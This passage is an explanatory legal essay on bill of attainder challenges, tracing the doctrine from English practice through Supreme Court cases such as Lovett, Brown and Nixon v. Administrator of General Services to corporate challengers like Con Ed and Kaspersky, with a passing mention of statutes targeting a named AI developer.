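# Bill of attainder challenges to statutes that single out named technology companies

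## What is a bill of attainder, and how do courts recognize one?

A bill of attainder is a law that declares an identified person or group guilty and punishes them without a judicial trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Article I, section 9, clause 3, which binds Congress, reads: "No Bill of Attainder or ex post facto Law shall be passed." Section 10 of the same article puts a matching ban on the states. (An ex post facto law makes conduct criminal, or raises the penalty for it, after the conduct has taken place. Challengers often plead both bans together.)

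For most of American history, those who invoked the clause were individuals, including a priest, a few lawyers and civil servants, and a dock worker. More recently, technology companies have invoked it. Congress has passed statutes that name Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software; Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment; and TikTok, the video-sharing app. Each company challenged its statute in court as a bill of attainder and lost. No court has yet considered a statute that would seize a named AI developer, but a judge reviewing one would start from the same precedents.

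A challenger must prove specificity, meaning that the law applies to a named or easily identified person or group, and punishment, meaning that the law inflicts a penalty and not merely a burden. If Congress names the target in the statute, specificity is usually easy to prove. Punishment is harder to prove because many ordinary laws also harm someone, sometimes severely. In *Huawei v. United States* (2019), the Congressional Research Service advised members of Congress that courts rarely find a law to be a bill of attainder, even when it deliberately burdens one target.

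### English practice and the American objection

Parliament often passed bills of attainder between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, mostly against people who had tried to overthrow the government or seemed likely to try. In the strict English sense, a bill of attainder imposed death, generally along with "corruption of blood," which stopped the condemned person's heirs from inheriting his property. A bill of pains and penalties worked the same way but imposed a lesser punishment, such as banishing the target, taking away his vote or barring his sons from Parliament. The bill of attainder clause in the U.S. Constitution covers both kinds of bill.

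Chief Justice Earl Warren collected these examples in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Brown* (1965), along with variations in the old bills that still matter. Most bills named their victims, but a few only described them. Some let the victim escape the penalty, for instance by swearing allegiance. Some were preventive, meaning that Parliament acted against people for what it feared they would do next.

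During the Revolution, all thirteen American legislatures also passed laws against the Tories, the colonists who stayed loyal to Britain. Many of those laws were attainders or bills of pains and penalties, some of which confiscated Loyalist property. In 1787 the Constitutional Convention banned the practice unanimously and without debate. The lack of debate makes it hard to know exactly what the delegates thought they were banning, so Warren had to look for their reasons in what they wrote elsewhere.

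Alexander Hamilton wrote that if a legislature could banish whomever it found "obnoxious, without hearing or trial, no man can be safe," and warned that a free people in a moment of anger might set a precedent that later ruined them. James Madison, in the *Federalist*, called bills of attainder contrary to the first principles of the social compact. Chief Justice Warren added that legislatures are poorly suited to act as tribunals because they are large and depend on voters, and that they judge worst when the public is most excited. He quoted the historian Macaulay's account of how Parliament condemned Sir John Fenwick in the 1690s, with several hundred gentlemen serving as both judge and jury. Most had made up their minds beforehand, and they wandered in and out of the chamber, hearing only fragments of the accusation and the defense.

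### The test oaths and the three civil servants

The first successful challenges in the Supreme Court came out of the Civil War. Missouri's 1865 constitution barred people from many professions unless they swore that they had never supported or sympathized with the Confederacy. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the test oath cases, a person had to disclaim nearly a hundred acts. A state court convicted John Cummings, a Catholic priest, of teaching and preaching without taking the oath.

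In *Cummings v. Missouri* (1867), Justice Stephen Field, writing for the majority, defined a bill of attainder as "a legislative act which inflicts punishment without a judicial trial." He objected that a legislature passing one acts as a judge, pronouncing guilt and fixing the penalty without being bound by rules of evidence. Field did not accept that Missouri's oath for preachers was a professional qualification like a license, because many of the acts it listed had no bearing on fitness to preach. He concluded that Missouri had demanded the oath "to reach the person, not the calling," and that exclusion from a lawful occupation was therefore a punishment. The clause applied even though the Missouri constitution never named Cummings, because everyone knew whom the oath would exclude.

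The Court decided *Ex parte Garland* the same day. Congress had required a similar oath of every lawyer who practiced in the federal courts. Augustus Garland of Arkansas had held office under the Confederacy, so he could not take the oath and could not practice there, according to Oxford University Press's account of the case. The Court struck down that requirement too, and both votes were five to four. In both cases the men had lost their professions over something in their past that they could not undo, a fact the Court would emphasize a century later. In 1872 the Court struck down a West Virginia law that required a similar oath from people seeking to reopen certain court judgments.

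The clause then saw little use in the Supreme Court for about seventy years, until Congress targeted three federal employees. In February 1943 Martin Dies, who chaired the House committee on "un-American activities," read out a list of 39 federal workers whom he called "irresponsible, unrepresentative, crackpot, radical bureaucrats" and affiliates of Communist front organizations. He urged Congress to stop paying them, and four days later a member offered an amendment to do so. The debate, which the Supreme Court recounted in *United States v. Lovett* (1946), lasted several days. Some members accepted Dies's speech as proof, while others called the idea "legislative lynching" and wanted the accused to have a hearing.

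A subcommittee of the Appropriations Committee looked into the charges behind closed doors. *Essay No. 69* of the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution notes that the accused had no lawyer and could not see the FBI reports against them. Congress then named Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. in an appropriations act that barred them from federal pay after November 15, 1943, except as jurors or soldiers, unless the President reappointed them with the Senate's consent. Their agencies had no complaint about their work and kept them on without pay for a while. The three men then sued for their wages.

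In *Lovett*, the Solicitor General agreed with the three employees that the provision was a bill of attainder, so Congress had to appoint a special counsel to defend it. He argued that the provision was merely a decision about how to spend public money, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and which courts may not review. The Supreme Court looked at the provision's purpose and effect rather than its form. It found that Congress had set out to bar the three permanently from government service because of what it thought of their politics, not to save on salaries, and had damaged their reputations and their chances of earning a living. The Court held that this was punishment, and that putting it in a spending bill made it no less effective than an act that openly called them criminals.

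### Harsh laws that survived

Many licensing laws can exclude people from a profession without unconstitutionally punishing them, and *Hawker v. New York* (1898) best explains why. In 1878 a New York court convicted Hawker, a doctor, of performing an abortion and sentenced him to ten years. In 1893 the state legislature passed a public health law that made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practice medicine. Hawker kept treating patients, and in 1896 a grand jury indicted him for examining a patient and prescribing for her. The court fined him $250.

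Hawker complained that the law was ex post facto, and it must have looked to him like a second punishment for an old offense. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that a state may require doctors to have good character and that a felony conviction is some evidence about character. "It is not, as a rule, the good people who commit crime," the Court observed. It conceded that the test would sometimes be harsh, since a felon may reform. Cummings and Hawker suffered much the same loss, and neither could change his past. Their cases came out differently because the Court could connect a felony with the practice of medicine, but could not connect sympathy for the South with the ability to say Mass.

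The U.S. Supreme Court greatly extended that idea in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor immigrated to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913. He belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was lawful. He and his employers paid into Social Security from 1936 to 1955. In 1954 Congress provided that people deported on certain grounds, including past Communist Party membership, would lose their old-age benefits. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his payments.

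Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, applied the test from *Cummings*, under which a disqualification was punishment if lawmakers were aiming at the person, but not if they were concerned with an activity or a status, however harsh its effect on an individual. Harlan thought cutting off Nestor's benefits was not punishment. He reasoned that Social Security payments help the American economy because pensioners spend them, and a man living permanently in Bulgaria would spend his there. Nestor had also lost only a "noncontractual governmental benefit," and the government had not imprisoned or restrained him. Harlan also made later challenges harder by holding that "only the clearest proof" of a punitive purpose would justify striking down a law whose terms did not themselves reveal one.

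This explanation of Congress's purpose is not very convincing, because citizens who retired abroad kept their benefits, and so did some deportees, depending on why the government had expelled them. Harlan replied that Congress might have overlooked those groups or thought them too small to matter, and that he would not choose the one explanation that made the law void. Justice Hugo Black, who had written *Lovett*, dissented. He objected that the man had been branded, "without a court trial," as unworthy to receive what he had paid for.

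### Rules for legislatures, verdicts for courts

Five years later the Court ruled the other way. Archie Brown had worked on the San Francisco docks for more than 25 years and had been an open Communist the whole time. His union local elected him to its executive board in 1959, 1960 and 1961. A federal act of 1959 made it a crime for anyone who belonged to the Communist Party, or had belonged in the previous five years, to serve as a union officer, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes. Nobody accused Brown of ever proposing one, but a jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

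Warren's opinion in *Brown* is the fullest statement of the separation-of-powers reading of the clause. On this reading, the framers wanted to keep legislators from doing the work of judges, a broader aim than banning an obsolete parliamentary procedure. Congress may bar anyone who commits certain acts or has certain characteristics from holding union office, but it must leave courts and juries to decide who fits the description. In the 1959 act, Congress did both when it examined the habits of Communists, found them dangerous, and wrote that finding into the statute as a disqualification. The Court said it took no view on whether Communists were likely to call political strikes, but objected that Congress had decided the matter itself.

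Legislators often sort people into classes, and the government cited the Banking Act of 1933 as an example. The Act kept officers and employees of securities underwriters from also serving as officers, directors or employees of certain banks. Warren thought the banking rule was different because it reflected a temptation that would affect anyone holding both positions, so "underwriter" and "bank officer" were only shorthand for the conflict of interest. Similarly, he said, a law that keeps people with a certain disease from operating dangerous machinery may name the disease instead of listing its symptoms, such as seizures. Party membership could not serve as this kind of shorthand because members do not all share the party's worst aims.

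Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, reasonably disagreed. Not every underwriter would misuse a seat at a bank either, and underwriters are not the only people with conflicts of interest. In both the banking rule and the union rule, Congress was judging how a class of people would probably behave. White also questioned how *Hawker* could stand under the majority's reasoning, since New York had disqualified every felon without asking a court whether a particular felon had reformed. Taken to its limit, the separation-of-powers reading would invalidate many useful laws, and the Court has never taken it that far.

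Part of *Brown* bears more directly on statutes that Congress defends on national security grounds. The government argued that the union ban was not punishment because Congress wanted to prevent strikes, not avenge past acts. Warren called it "archaic" to equate punishment with retribution. Society imprisons people partly to stop them from doing more harm, and imprisonment is still punishment. The old attainders were often precautions too. So a legislature cannot avoid the clause simply by showing that it acted to prevent future harm.

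### The three tests of punishment

*Brown* explains who may pass judgment more clearly than it explains how to tell a penalty from a burden. The Supreme Court addressed that problem in 1977, when it rejected a challenge by former President Richard Nixon, and restated the resulting tests in *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research Group* (1984). Under the historical test, courts ask whether the burden is of a kind traditionally considered legislative punishment. Under the functional test, they ask whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, can reasonably be said to further nonpunitive purposes. Under the motivational test, they ask whether the legislative record shows that Congress intended to punish.

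The historical list of punishments begins with death, imprisonment, banishment and the punitive confiscation of property. American courts added bars on particular jobs or professions in *Cummings*, *Garland*, *Lovett* and *Brown*. Courts also apply a functional test, because Congress might devise a penalty that no English parliament thought of.

The 1984 case concerned the military draft. Federal law required young men to register for it, and more than half a million had not. In 1982 Congress made them ineligible for federal student aid. Six anonymous students who had not registered, and who said they needed the money, challenged the law in Minnesota. The trial judge sided with them and blocked the law nationwide. He read it as excluding anyone who had failed to register within 30 days of his eighteenth birthday, even if he registered later. Read that way, the law resembled the Missouri oath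 because it disqualified people for something they had already done.

Chief Justice Warren Burger reversed him, mainly because he read the statute differently. Congress had told the Secretary of Education to give every rejected applicant at least 30 days' notice in which to show that he had registered. That grace period would be pointless if late registration did not count, so a student could end the burden at any time by registering. Burger concluded that the law lacked specificity because it applied to a present condition that the student could correct, whereas the former Confederates could not change their past. The student's ability to end the burden also weighed heavily against calling it punishment. Quoting an older contempt of court case, Burger wrote that the students "carry the keys of their prison in their own pockets."

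Registering late could expose a man to prosecution, because missing the deadline was a crime and he had to give the draft authorities his date of birth, which showed that he had missed it. The students argued separately that this violated the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, and they lost that claim too.

Burger still applied the tests. Under the historical test, he treated the loss of student aid as he thought *Flemming* had treated the loss of a pension, as the withholding of a benefit, which is much less severe than prison or banishment. Under the functional test, he found two nonpunitive purposes, getting more men to register and reserving scarce money for those who met their obligations. The means fit these purposes because the men who had to register and the students who wanted aid were largely the same people. Congress had also cut off men who had merely forgotten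 to register along with those who refused. Burger took this as a sign of regulation, since punitive laws ordinarily target the willful, though it could as easily count against the statute. Under the motivational test, he dismissed angry remarks by individual legislators because a few speeches were not the "unmistakable evidence" of punitive intent that the Court required. He gave little or no weight to statements by opponents who had called the bill a punishment.

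The government also argued that the law provided a trial, because a student could dispute the facts at a hearing before the Secretary and then go to court. The justices called this argument meritless. The absence of a judicial trial is formally a third requirement of the claim, but it hardly ever decides a case.

In *Brown* the Court had said that a law can be an attainder even if its targets can escape it, and some Revolutionary attainders did spare anyone who swore allegiance. Burger gave the possibility of escape much more weight. The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the opinions. To escape the law in *Brown*, a union officer had to give up his political affiliation, and one who resigned from the Communist Party in 1961 was still disqualified for five years. A student only had to register for the draft, which the law already required of every man his age.

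Few challenges have succeeded under the three tests. The best known is *Foretich v. United States*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2003. Elizabeth Morgan had accused her former husband, Eric Foretich, of sexually abusing their young daughter. He denied it, and no court found that he had done it. When a judge ordered visits, Morgan hid the child and went to jail for contempt rather than say where the girl was. In 1996, after the case had become famous, Congress used a provision in a transportation spending bill to bar the District of Columbia's courts from granting Foretich visits without his daughter's consent. The provision named nobody, but its conditions fit only this family.

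The appeals court held that the law was a bill of attainder. The government argued that Congress was protecting a child. The judges replied that a legislature with that aim would ordinarily write a rule for all children in such cases, and that this law helped only one. They also found that it burdened Foretich severely. Congress had in effect declared him a child abuser after the courts had declined to, and on that basis had taken away his chance of seeing his daughter. By 2003 she was an adult, so courts could no longer order visits, but the appeals court still decided the case because the damage to his reputation remained.

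## How could Congress take one named president's papers without punishing him?

*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) is the U.S. Supreme Court's closest precedent for a statute that takes what a named party owns. Richard Nixon complained that Congress had seized his property, whereas Robert Lovett and Archie Brown had lost their positions. Seven of the nine justices upheld the statute.

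### The agreement and the Act

Nixon resigned on August 9, 1974, less than two weeks after the House Judiciary Committee voted to recommend his impeachment over Watergate, the scandal that grew out of a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. He left behind about 42 million pages of documents and 880 tape recordings, and he told government archivists to ship all of it to him in California. The Watergate special prosecutor still needed the material, so the shipment stopped. President Gerald Ford asked the Attorney General who owned the material. The Attorney General thought Nixon did, since former presidents had always kept their papers and no statute said otherwise. He added that the public had an interest in such papers that might justify some limits on the owner's rights.

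On September 8, the day Ford pardoned Nixon, Arthur Sampson announced that he had reached an agreement with the former president over his papers and tapes. Sampson headed the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and then also ran the National Archives. Nixon kept title to all the materials, and the GSA would store them near his California home behind locks that needed two keys, one of them his. For three years Nixon could copy documents but not withdraw the originals, and after that he could take back any he wanted. The tapes would stay in storage for five years and then pass to the United States, but Sampson would have to destroy any tape Nixon chose, and all of them when Nixon died or on September 1, 1984, whichever came first.

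Ten days later, 13 senators introduced a bill to override the agreement, and Ford signed it in December. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-526* (1974) names Nixon in its first lines, which give its purpose as protecting "tape recordings of conversations involving former President Richard M. Nixon." In Title I, the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act, Congress told the head of the GSA to take "complete possession and control" of the tapes and papers of Nixon's presidency, regardless of what he had promised Nixon. Archivists would sort the material, return what was private and write rules for public access to the rest. Prosecutors and litigants could subpoena it, subject to any privilege Nixon raised. Only the federal trial court in Washington could hear challenges, and it could order just compensation if it found that the Act had deprived anyone of private property. Title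 II set up a commission to study the records of federal officials in general.

Nixon sued the next day. The attainder claim was the last of his five constitutional objections. The GSA's rules on public access had not yet taken effect, so the justices decided only whether the government could take custody of the material and have archivists screen it.

### Why naming Nixon did not settle the matter

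Nixon relied almost entirely on *Brown*. He argued that Congress had judged him to be guilty of misconduct and an "unreliable custodian" of his own papers, and had burdened him but no other president. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, replied that this argument "obviously proves far too much." Anyone who dislikes a law can say that Congress should have covered more people. If Congress had taken the papers of all presidents, a challenger could have asked why it had spared the rest of the executive branch, or everyone else who held government papers. Brennan wrote that the clause does not limit Congress to "legislating for the universe, or legislating only benefits ..." In a footnote he cited a 1974 decision in which the Court had upheld the transfer of eight railroads' property to a corporation organized by the government.

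Brennan then explained why Congress had reason to deal with Nixon alone. The papers of every president from Hoover to Johnson were already in working presidential libraries. Only Nixon had signed a contract that called for the destruction of some of his. He also had phlebitis, an inflammation of the veins that can cause dangerous clots, and the government's lawyers warned that the tapes might be destroyed if he died. Congress could wait for the commission's advice before dealing with future presidents. Brennan therefore concluded that Nixon "constituted a legitimate class of one." Under this reasoning, Congress may name a single target if that target differs from all others in a way that matters to a nonpunitive purpose.

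The legal effect of calling Nixon a "legitimate class of one" is unclear. Brennan went on to consider what would follow "even if the specificity element were deemed to be satisfied here," as though a legitimate class of one might not count as specific at all. That is hard to accept, because the statute names Nixon in its opening lines. The idea makes more sense as a response to the suspicion that Congress singled out one person to punish him, since a good reason for singling him out makes that less likely. Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the opinion but also wrote separately, understood it this way.

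Brennan's reason also covers only part of the Act. The danger to the tapes explains why Congress would quickly forbid anyone to destroy them, but not why the government should keep millions of pages permanently and open them to the public. To justify that, Brennan had to look at the Act's other purposes.

### Confiscation with compensation

Brennan first looked to history. He wrote that English and American legislatures had left a "ready checklist" of punishments, and that a law imposing one of them on a named person would be "immediately constitutionally suspect." The checklist included "the punitive confiscation of property by the sovereign." As an example, he cited John Parrock. A Revolutionary legislature had attainted Parrock of treason, seized his estate and put it up for sale.

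If the papers belonged to Nixon, his position looked a little like Parrock's. Brennan answered that Congress had provided for payment. The compensation provision, he wrote, "undercuts even a colorable contention that the Government has punitively confiscated appellant's property," because just compensation leaves an owner in the same financial position as if the government had taken nothing. He concluded that no feature of the Act fell within the historical meaning of legislative punishment.

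Brennan did not decide whether the papers were Nixon's. He called the question unsettled and said it made no difference, since a court could order payment if Nixon turned out to be the owner. A promise to pay if Nixon could prove a loss therefore defeated this part of the claim, though nobody had paid him anything at that point. Brennan went on to apply the other two tests, so he did not hold that compensation always saves a seizure from being an attainder, a point that would matter to a named AI lab.

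Under the functional test, Brennan found two nonpunitive purposes, both set out in the Committee on House Administration's report, *Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act* (1974). Prosecutors needed the material to complete the Watergate cases, and the public had an interest in seeing historically important records. He thought both purposes plainly legitimate, because Congress may secure evidence for criminal trials and since the 1890s the Court had let it take land to preserve historical sites such as Gettysburg. He added that eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays, covers personal effects and intangible property as well as land.

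Brennan's comparison of the Act to eminent domain probably explains more of the decision than the phrase about a class of one. He made the comparison earlier in the opinion, when he rejected Nixon's privacy claim, and called the Act "a particularized legislative judgment, supplemented by judicial review." When the government condemns a farm for a highway, it has to pick out that farm, and nobody infers that it is punishing the farmer. If Nixon's papers were like the farm, it was unremarkable that Congress had named him.

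### The legislative record

Under the motivational test, Brennan looked for signs that Congress had wanted to punish Nixon and found none. The committees' explanations of the bill were almost entirely about the agreement with Sampson and what would be destroyed under it. When an opponent, Senator Roman Hruska, said that the bill resembled an attainder, its sponsor Sam Ervin answered that it was nothing like one and contained no word accusing Nixon of breaking the law. Brennan contrasted this with *Lovett*, where a House report had called the three employees subversive and unfit for government work.

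The evidence that Congress did not mean to punish Nixon was slightly weaker than Brennan suggested. Congress had told the GSA that its rules on access should take into account the need to give the public "the full truth" about the "abuses of governmental power" known as Watergate. That wording assumes that Nixon's administration had committed abuses. Still, publishing evidence about a man is different from punishing him, and Congress told the GSA in the same list to consider everyone's right to a fair trial.

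Brennan also thought several details of the Act were inconsistent with a wish to punish. Nixon complained that he had lost control of the material, but Congress had placed it with the GSA, the agency he had chosen to hold it for at least three years. He also complained that he had lost ready access, but the Act let him or anyone he designated consult the material "at all times," which the trial court had read to include copying. In response to his complaint of confiscation, Brennan pointed again to the compensation provision. Congress had also preserved for Nixon "all of the protections that inhere in a judicial proceeding." He could bring any legal claim to court, and the judges had to give it priority over their other cases.

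Finally, the Court considered whether Congress could have reached its goal in a less burdensome way. If it could have, a court may suspect that Congress wanted the extra burden for its own sake. Nixon suggested that Congress could have let the Attorney General or the GSA sue to stop any unreliable custodian from disposing of presidential papers. A judge would then have held a hearing and decided whether Nixon was unreliable. Brennan agreed that Congress might have done this. But he thought Congress could reasonably have believed that a full trial of Nixon's conduct and reliability would be at least as intrusive and punitive, especially as Nixon had recently fought a court's demand for his tapes all the way to the Supreme Court.

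This reply is clever but incomplete, because Congress had another alternative besides Nixon's proposal. It could have banned the destruction of the material, left it where it was and let prosecutors use subpoenas. Brennan's best answer to that is in his discussion of privacy. Nixon had never separated his official papers from his private ones, so someone had to go through all of them, and Congress did not trust him to do it. An archivist would apply the same standards throughout, and a court could review the results. That is a sensible reason for custody, but it depends on distrust of Nixon, which Nixon said was the real basis of the Act.

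Nixon finally asked the justices to consider the political mood of 1974. Brennan answered that the Court could not strike down a law based on its own reading of recent history. It could consider only the Act's terms, what the members who voted for it had said they intended, and whether its effects had a legitimate explanation. That approach gives a considerable advantage to a Congress that is careful about how it drafts a law and what its members say about it, even when the country is angry.

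### Stevens's doubts

Six justices, including Brennan, supported the attainder part of the opinion. Justice Byron White agreed that the Act was not punishment but wrote separately. He doubted that the government could take a person's purely private letters merely because it wanted to preserve them for their historical value and offered to pay, even if it had no wish to punish.

Stevens was more troubled by the Act, which he called "humiliating" and thought implicitly condemned Nixon as someone who could not be trusted with his own papers. He noted that Parliament had typically aimed bills of attainder at once-powerful leaders, often for revenge. He quoted a speech in which the Earl of Carnarvon listed a century of English statesmen who had each helped to ruin a rival and were then ruined themselves. Stevens accepted *Flemming*, which upheld a law cutting off Social Security payments to a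 class of deported Communists. But he thought that taking the same benefit from one named person would surely be an attainder, because Congress rarely has a valid reason to legislate so narrowly.

He nevertheless voted to uphold the Act because Nixon had resigned and accepted a pardon, two facts that Brennan had not mentioned. Stevens thought these facts put Nixon in a different class from all other presidents, and that the case would not be a precedent for a law aimed at just one president. Later judges still relied on the decision in cases as different as Kaspersky's.

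Brennan gave a better reason than Stevens for treating Nixon as unique. A contract to destroy the tapes is obviously relevant to a law preserving them. A resignation and a pardon are relevant mainly because they suggest that Nixon had done something wrong, and a legislature may not punish suspected wrongdoing.

### The dissents

Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out this weakness. Stevens meant either that Nixon deserved what he got, which the clause forbids Congress to decide, or that Nixon's situation was unusual. Burger did not think that unusual people had less protection. He wrote that Congress could not have defended cancelling Nixon's pension by saying that no other president had behaved as Nixon had. The Court had protected Cummings, Garland, Lovett and Brown without asking whether they were to blame for anything.

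Burger proposed a simpler test, under which a law is a bill of attainder if it designates a particular person or group and arbitrarily deprives them of an existing right without a trial. He argued that taking property counts because Chief Justice John Marshall had written in 1810 that a bill of attainder "may confiscate" a man's property. Every president since Washington had treated his papers as his own, and a 1955 statute let former presidents place them in a library on terms they negotiated. Congress had taken both advantages away from Nixon alone. Burger saw no need to examine Congress's motive, citing *Brown* for the view that Congress can impose a punishment without wanting revenge.

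The pension example is less damaging than it looks, because Brennan's reasoning works only when the difference between the target and everyone else is relevant to the law's purpose. Cancelling Nixon's pension would not have preserved any tapes, so his uniqueness would have been irrelevant. Burger's own test is too broad, at least if a compulsory purchase counts as a deprivation. It might turn many laws that take a named owner's property into attainders, even when the government pays full price. His discussion of the clause never mentions the compensation provision, which was central to Brennan's. Seven years later, in his majority opinion in the student aid case, Burger applied the three tests that Brennan had set out, including the test of motive.

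His objection to the procedure was stronger, although he overstated it when he said that Nixon had no safeguards before or after the seizure, since the Act gave Nixon access to a court. But Congress set no deadline for the GSA to sort the papers. Although Brennan had said that the government should "promptly" give up whatever it conceded was purely private, the D.C. Circuit noted in 1998 that Nixon's estate was back in court more than twenty years later over a regulation that let the Archivist keep private material.

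Justice William Rehnquist also dissented, but he did not reach the attainder claim. He thought the Act violated the separation of powers because presidents and their advisers would speak less freely if Congress could later seize the record of what they said. But his criticism also bears on whether Nixon was a class of one. The majority had justified the Act by the needs of historians, the public and later presidents, and Rehnquist pointed out that these reasons apply to every president. A future Congress could use them to seize the papers of any outgoing president it disliked.

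He was right that the reasons were general. Nixon's case differed because of the threat of destruction, which explains the Act's urgency better than its reach. Congress soon acted on the general reasons too, passing the Presidential Records Act in 1978, which made the White House papers of future presidents public property, as the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. That rule for all later presidents makes it somewhat easier to believe that the 1974 Act was an emergency measure and not a vendetta. The argument about presidential independence has continued, however. The Trump administration argued in 2026 that the 1978 law is unconstitutional, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977)*.

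### What the government paid

The 1977 decision left open whether the government owed Nixon any money, and he sued for it in December 1980. In 1991 the trial court ruled that a president holds his papers only as "a trustee for the American people," and that Nixon had therefore lost nothing he owned. It added that even if the papers were his, Congress had only regulated his use of them.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling the following year. In *Nixon v. United States* (1992), Judge Harry Edwards reviewed two centuries of practice and found that presidents had not acted as trustees of their papers. Washington left his to a nephew, and Congress later paid $25,000 for most of them. Martin Van Buren destroyed letters while in office. Chester Arthur had three large garbage cans of papers burned. From Franklin Roosevelt onward, presidents gave their papers to the government in exchange for publicly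 supported libraries. Edwards held that this custom made the papers Nixon's property, as Burger had maintained, because no statute or clear common-law rule provided otherwise.

Edwards next held that the Act was a taking, meaning a government acquisition of private property for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Judges often weigh several factors to decide whether a regulation has gone so far that the government must pay, but they need not do so when the government physically occupies property. The Justice Department argued that this simpler rule covered only land, but Edwards saw no reason for that limit, because an owner can lose papers as completely as land. Nixon could still consult the papers, but he could no longer sell them, destroy them, bargain with them or keep other people out. Edwards wrote that a great public interest may justify a taking but "does not convert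 the taking into mere regulation."

Edwards did not reconsider whether the Act was constitutional, so both decisions stand, and together they hold that Congress took Nixon's property without punishing him. But the two decisions describe Nixon's position differently. In 1977 Brennan had treated Nixon's access to the papers and his right to raise objections as evidence that the Act was mild. Edwards found that Nixon's power to block the release of documents was not materially different from that of any member of the public. Brennan would probably still have upheld the Act on that description, given its purposes and the promise of payment, but he would have had more trouble presenting the burden as light.

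The government resisted paying even after it lost. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *No Tax Dollars for Nixon Estate*, reported and endorsed the Justice Department's position that the government owed nothing, because Nixon had not made the materials for profit and had meant to place them in a presidential library. Nixon died in 1994, and his estate continued the case. The Archivist of the United States, John Carlin, favored a settlement, partly because he feared what a jury might award. *Archives Seeks Settlement of Nixon Estate*, in the same newspaper, reported that an earlier proposal would have paid $26 million, including $8 million toward a new library building.

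On June 12, 2000, Nixon's estate and the government settled for $18 million. The Justice Department's *Government Announces Settlement Over Nixon Presidential Papers* (2000) puts the family's earlier request at up to $35 million plus 25 years of interest, more than $200 million in all. The settlement was much smaller than that but far more than the government had first offered, CBS News reported in *Nixon Estate Settles Gov't. Suit*. The compensation provision that had helped defeat Nixon's attainder claim in 1977 thus led to a payment 23 years later, after his death. Most of the money went to the lawyers and about $6 million to the foundation that ran his library, according to the Los Angeles Times. His family received about $90,000.

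## Does the clause protect companies, and has a company ever won?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a corporation can invoke the bill of attainder clause, and every challenger who has won there under the clause was an individual. Appeals courts have usually avoided the question by ruling against the company on other grounds. In *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), the D.C. Circuit assumed that the clause protects corporations because both sides assumed it. The court made the same assumption in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), where the government did not contest the point.

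The Second Circuit, in New York, was the first appeals court to decide whether the clause protects corporations. In *Consolidated Edison Company of New York, Inc. v. Pataki* (2002), it held that legislatures may not single out corporations for punishment, and it struck down a statute that had done so. The court found no earlier case in which a corporation had ultimately won on this ground.

### The arguments about corporations

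The clause forbids Congress to pass bills of attainder but does not specify whom it protects, whereas the Fifth Amendment refers to a "person." This difference slightly favors companies, since a limit on what Congress may do ought to apply whoever the target is. But "bill of attainder" was a technical term, and its original meaning weighs against them. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whom the Fifth Circuit quotes at length in *SBC Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), described attainder as the consequence of a death sentence; a corporation cannot be executed and has no heirs to disinherit.

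The clause covers lesser penalties such as confiscation as well as death sentences. This weakens the historical objection, because a company can lose property just as a person can.

Both sides of the debate over whether the clause protects companies can quote *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). When South Carolina challenged the Voting Rights Act, partly as a bill of attainder, the Supreme Court said that the clause does not protect states. It said the clause protects "individual persons and private groups" because they are "peculiarly vulnerable to nonjudicial determinations of guilt." A corporation might be a private group, but the phrase could equally mean a group of people, such as former Confederates. It is harder to call a large company peculiarly vulnerable. Judge Jerry Smith of the Fifth Circuit remarked that the regional telephone companies, with their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists,"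 were hardly helpless victims, though he would have ruled for them.

A later Supreme Court remark is more helpful to companies. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), a case about a different limit on Congress, the Court mentioned the clause in a footnote while discussing laws that burden "a single individual or firm." Neither statement was necessary to the decision in its case, so neither binds lower courts.

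Chief Judge John Walker, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion, began with the Supreme Court's distinction among constitutional rights. Corporations have rights to free speech and due process, but they lack "purely personal" rights such as the privilege against self-incrimination. Walker thought the Court had withheld rights from corporations where the government needed to inspect the companies to regulate them. A state has no similar need to punish a company by statute, because it can investigate and then prosecute. He also thought the clause serves much the same purpose as due process, since both guarantee a fair procedure before punishment.

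Walker's best argument is that when a legislature fines a company, its owners become poorer, so a clause that didn't cover companies would let legislators punish people through the firms they own. The Fifth Amendment's rule on taking property already protects companies, partly for that reason. His historical evidence was weaker. He pointed to English statutes that imposed legal disabilities on boroughs, but the one he cited dates from 1821, more than thirty years after the framers wrote the clause.

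The D.C. Circuit noted a limit to the shareholder argument. A fine on a company with a few owners plainly falls on those owners, but a rule that keeps the company out of one industry may not if they can enter that industry through another firm. Even a court that lets a company bring the claim may therefore find that the law burdens the company less than it would burden a person. The D.C. Circuit later added that companies do not feel disgrace as people do.

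### The outage at Indian Point

Consolidated Edison, or Con Ed, supplies electricity to New York City. In 2000 it owned Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant in Westchester County. The plant used four steam generators that Con Ed had bought from Westinghouse in 1972. By the late 1970s Westinghouse knew that the tubes in this model could corrode and fail. Seven of the eight plants that used the model had replaced it by 1997. Con Ed had bought replacements in 1985 but never installed them.

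On February 15, 2000, a tube cracked and let radioactive steam into water that was supposed to stay clean. Investigators found no increase in radiation outside the plant. Con Ed shut the plant down, finally put in the new generators, and restarted it by January 2001. During the shutdown, it bought electricity elsewhere and raised customers' bills to cover the expense.

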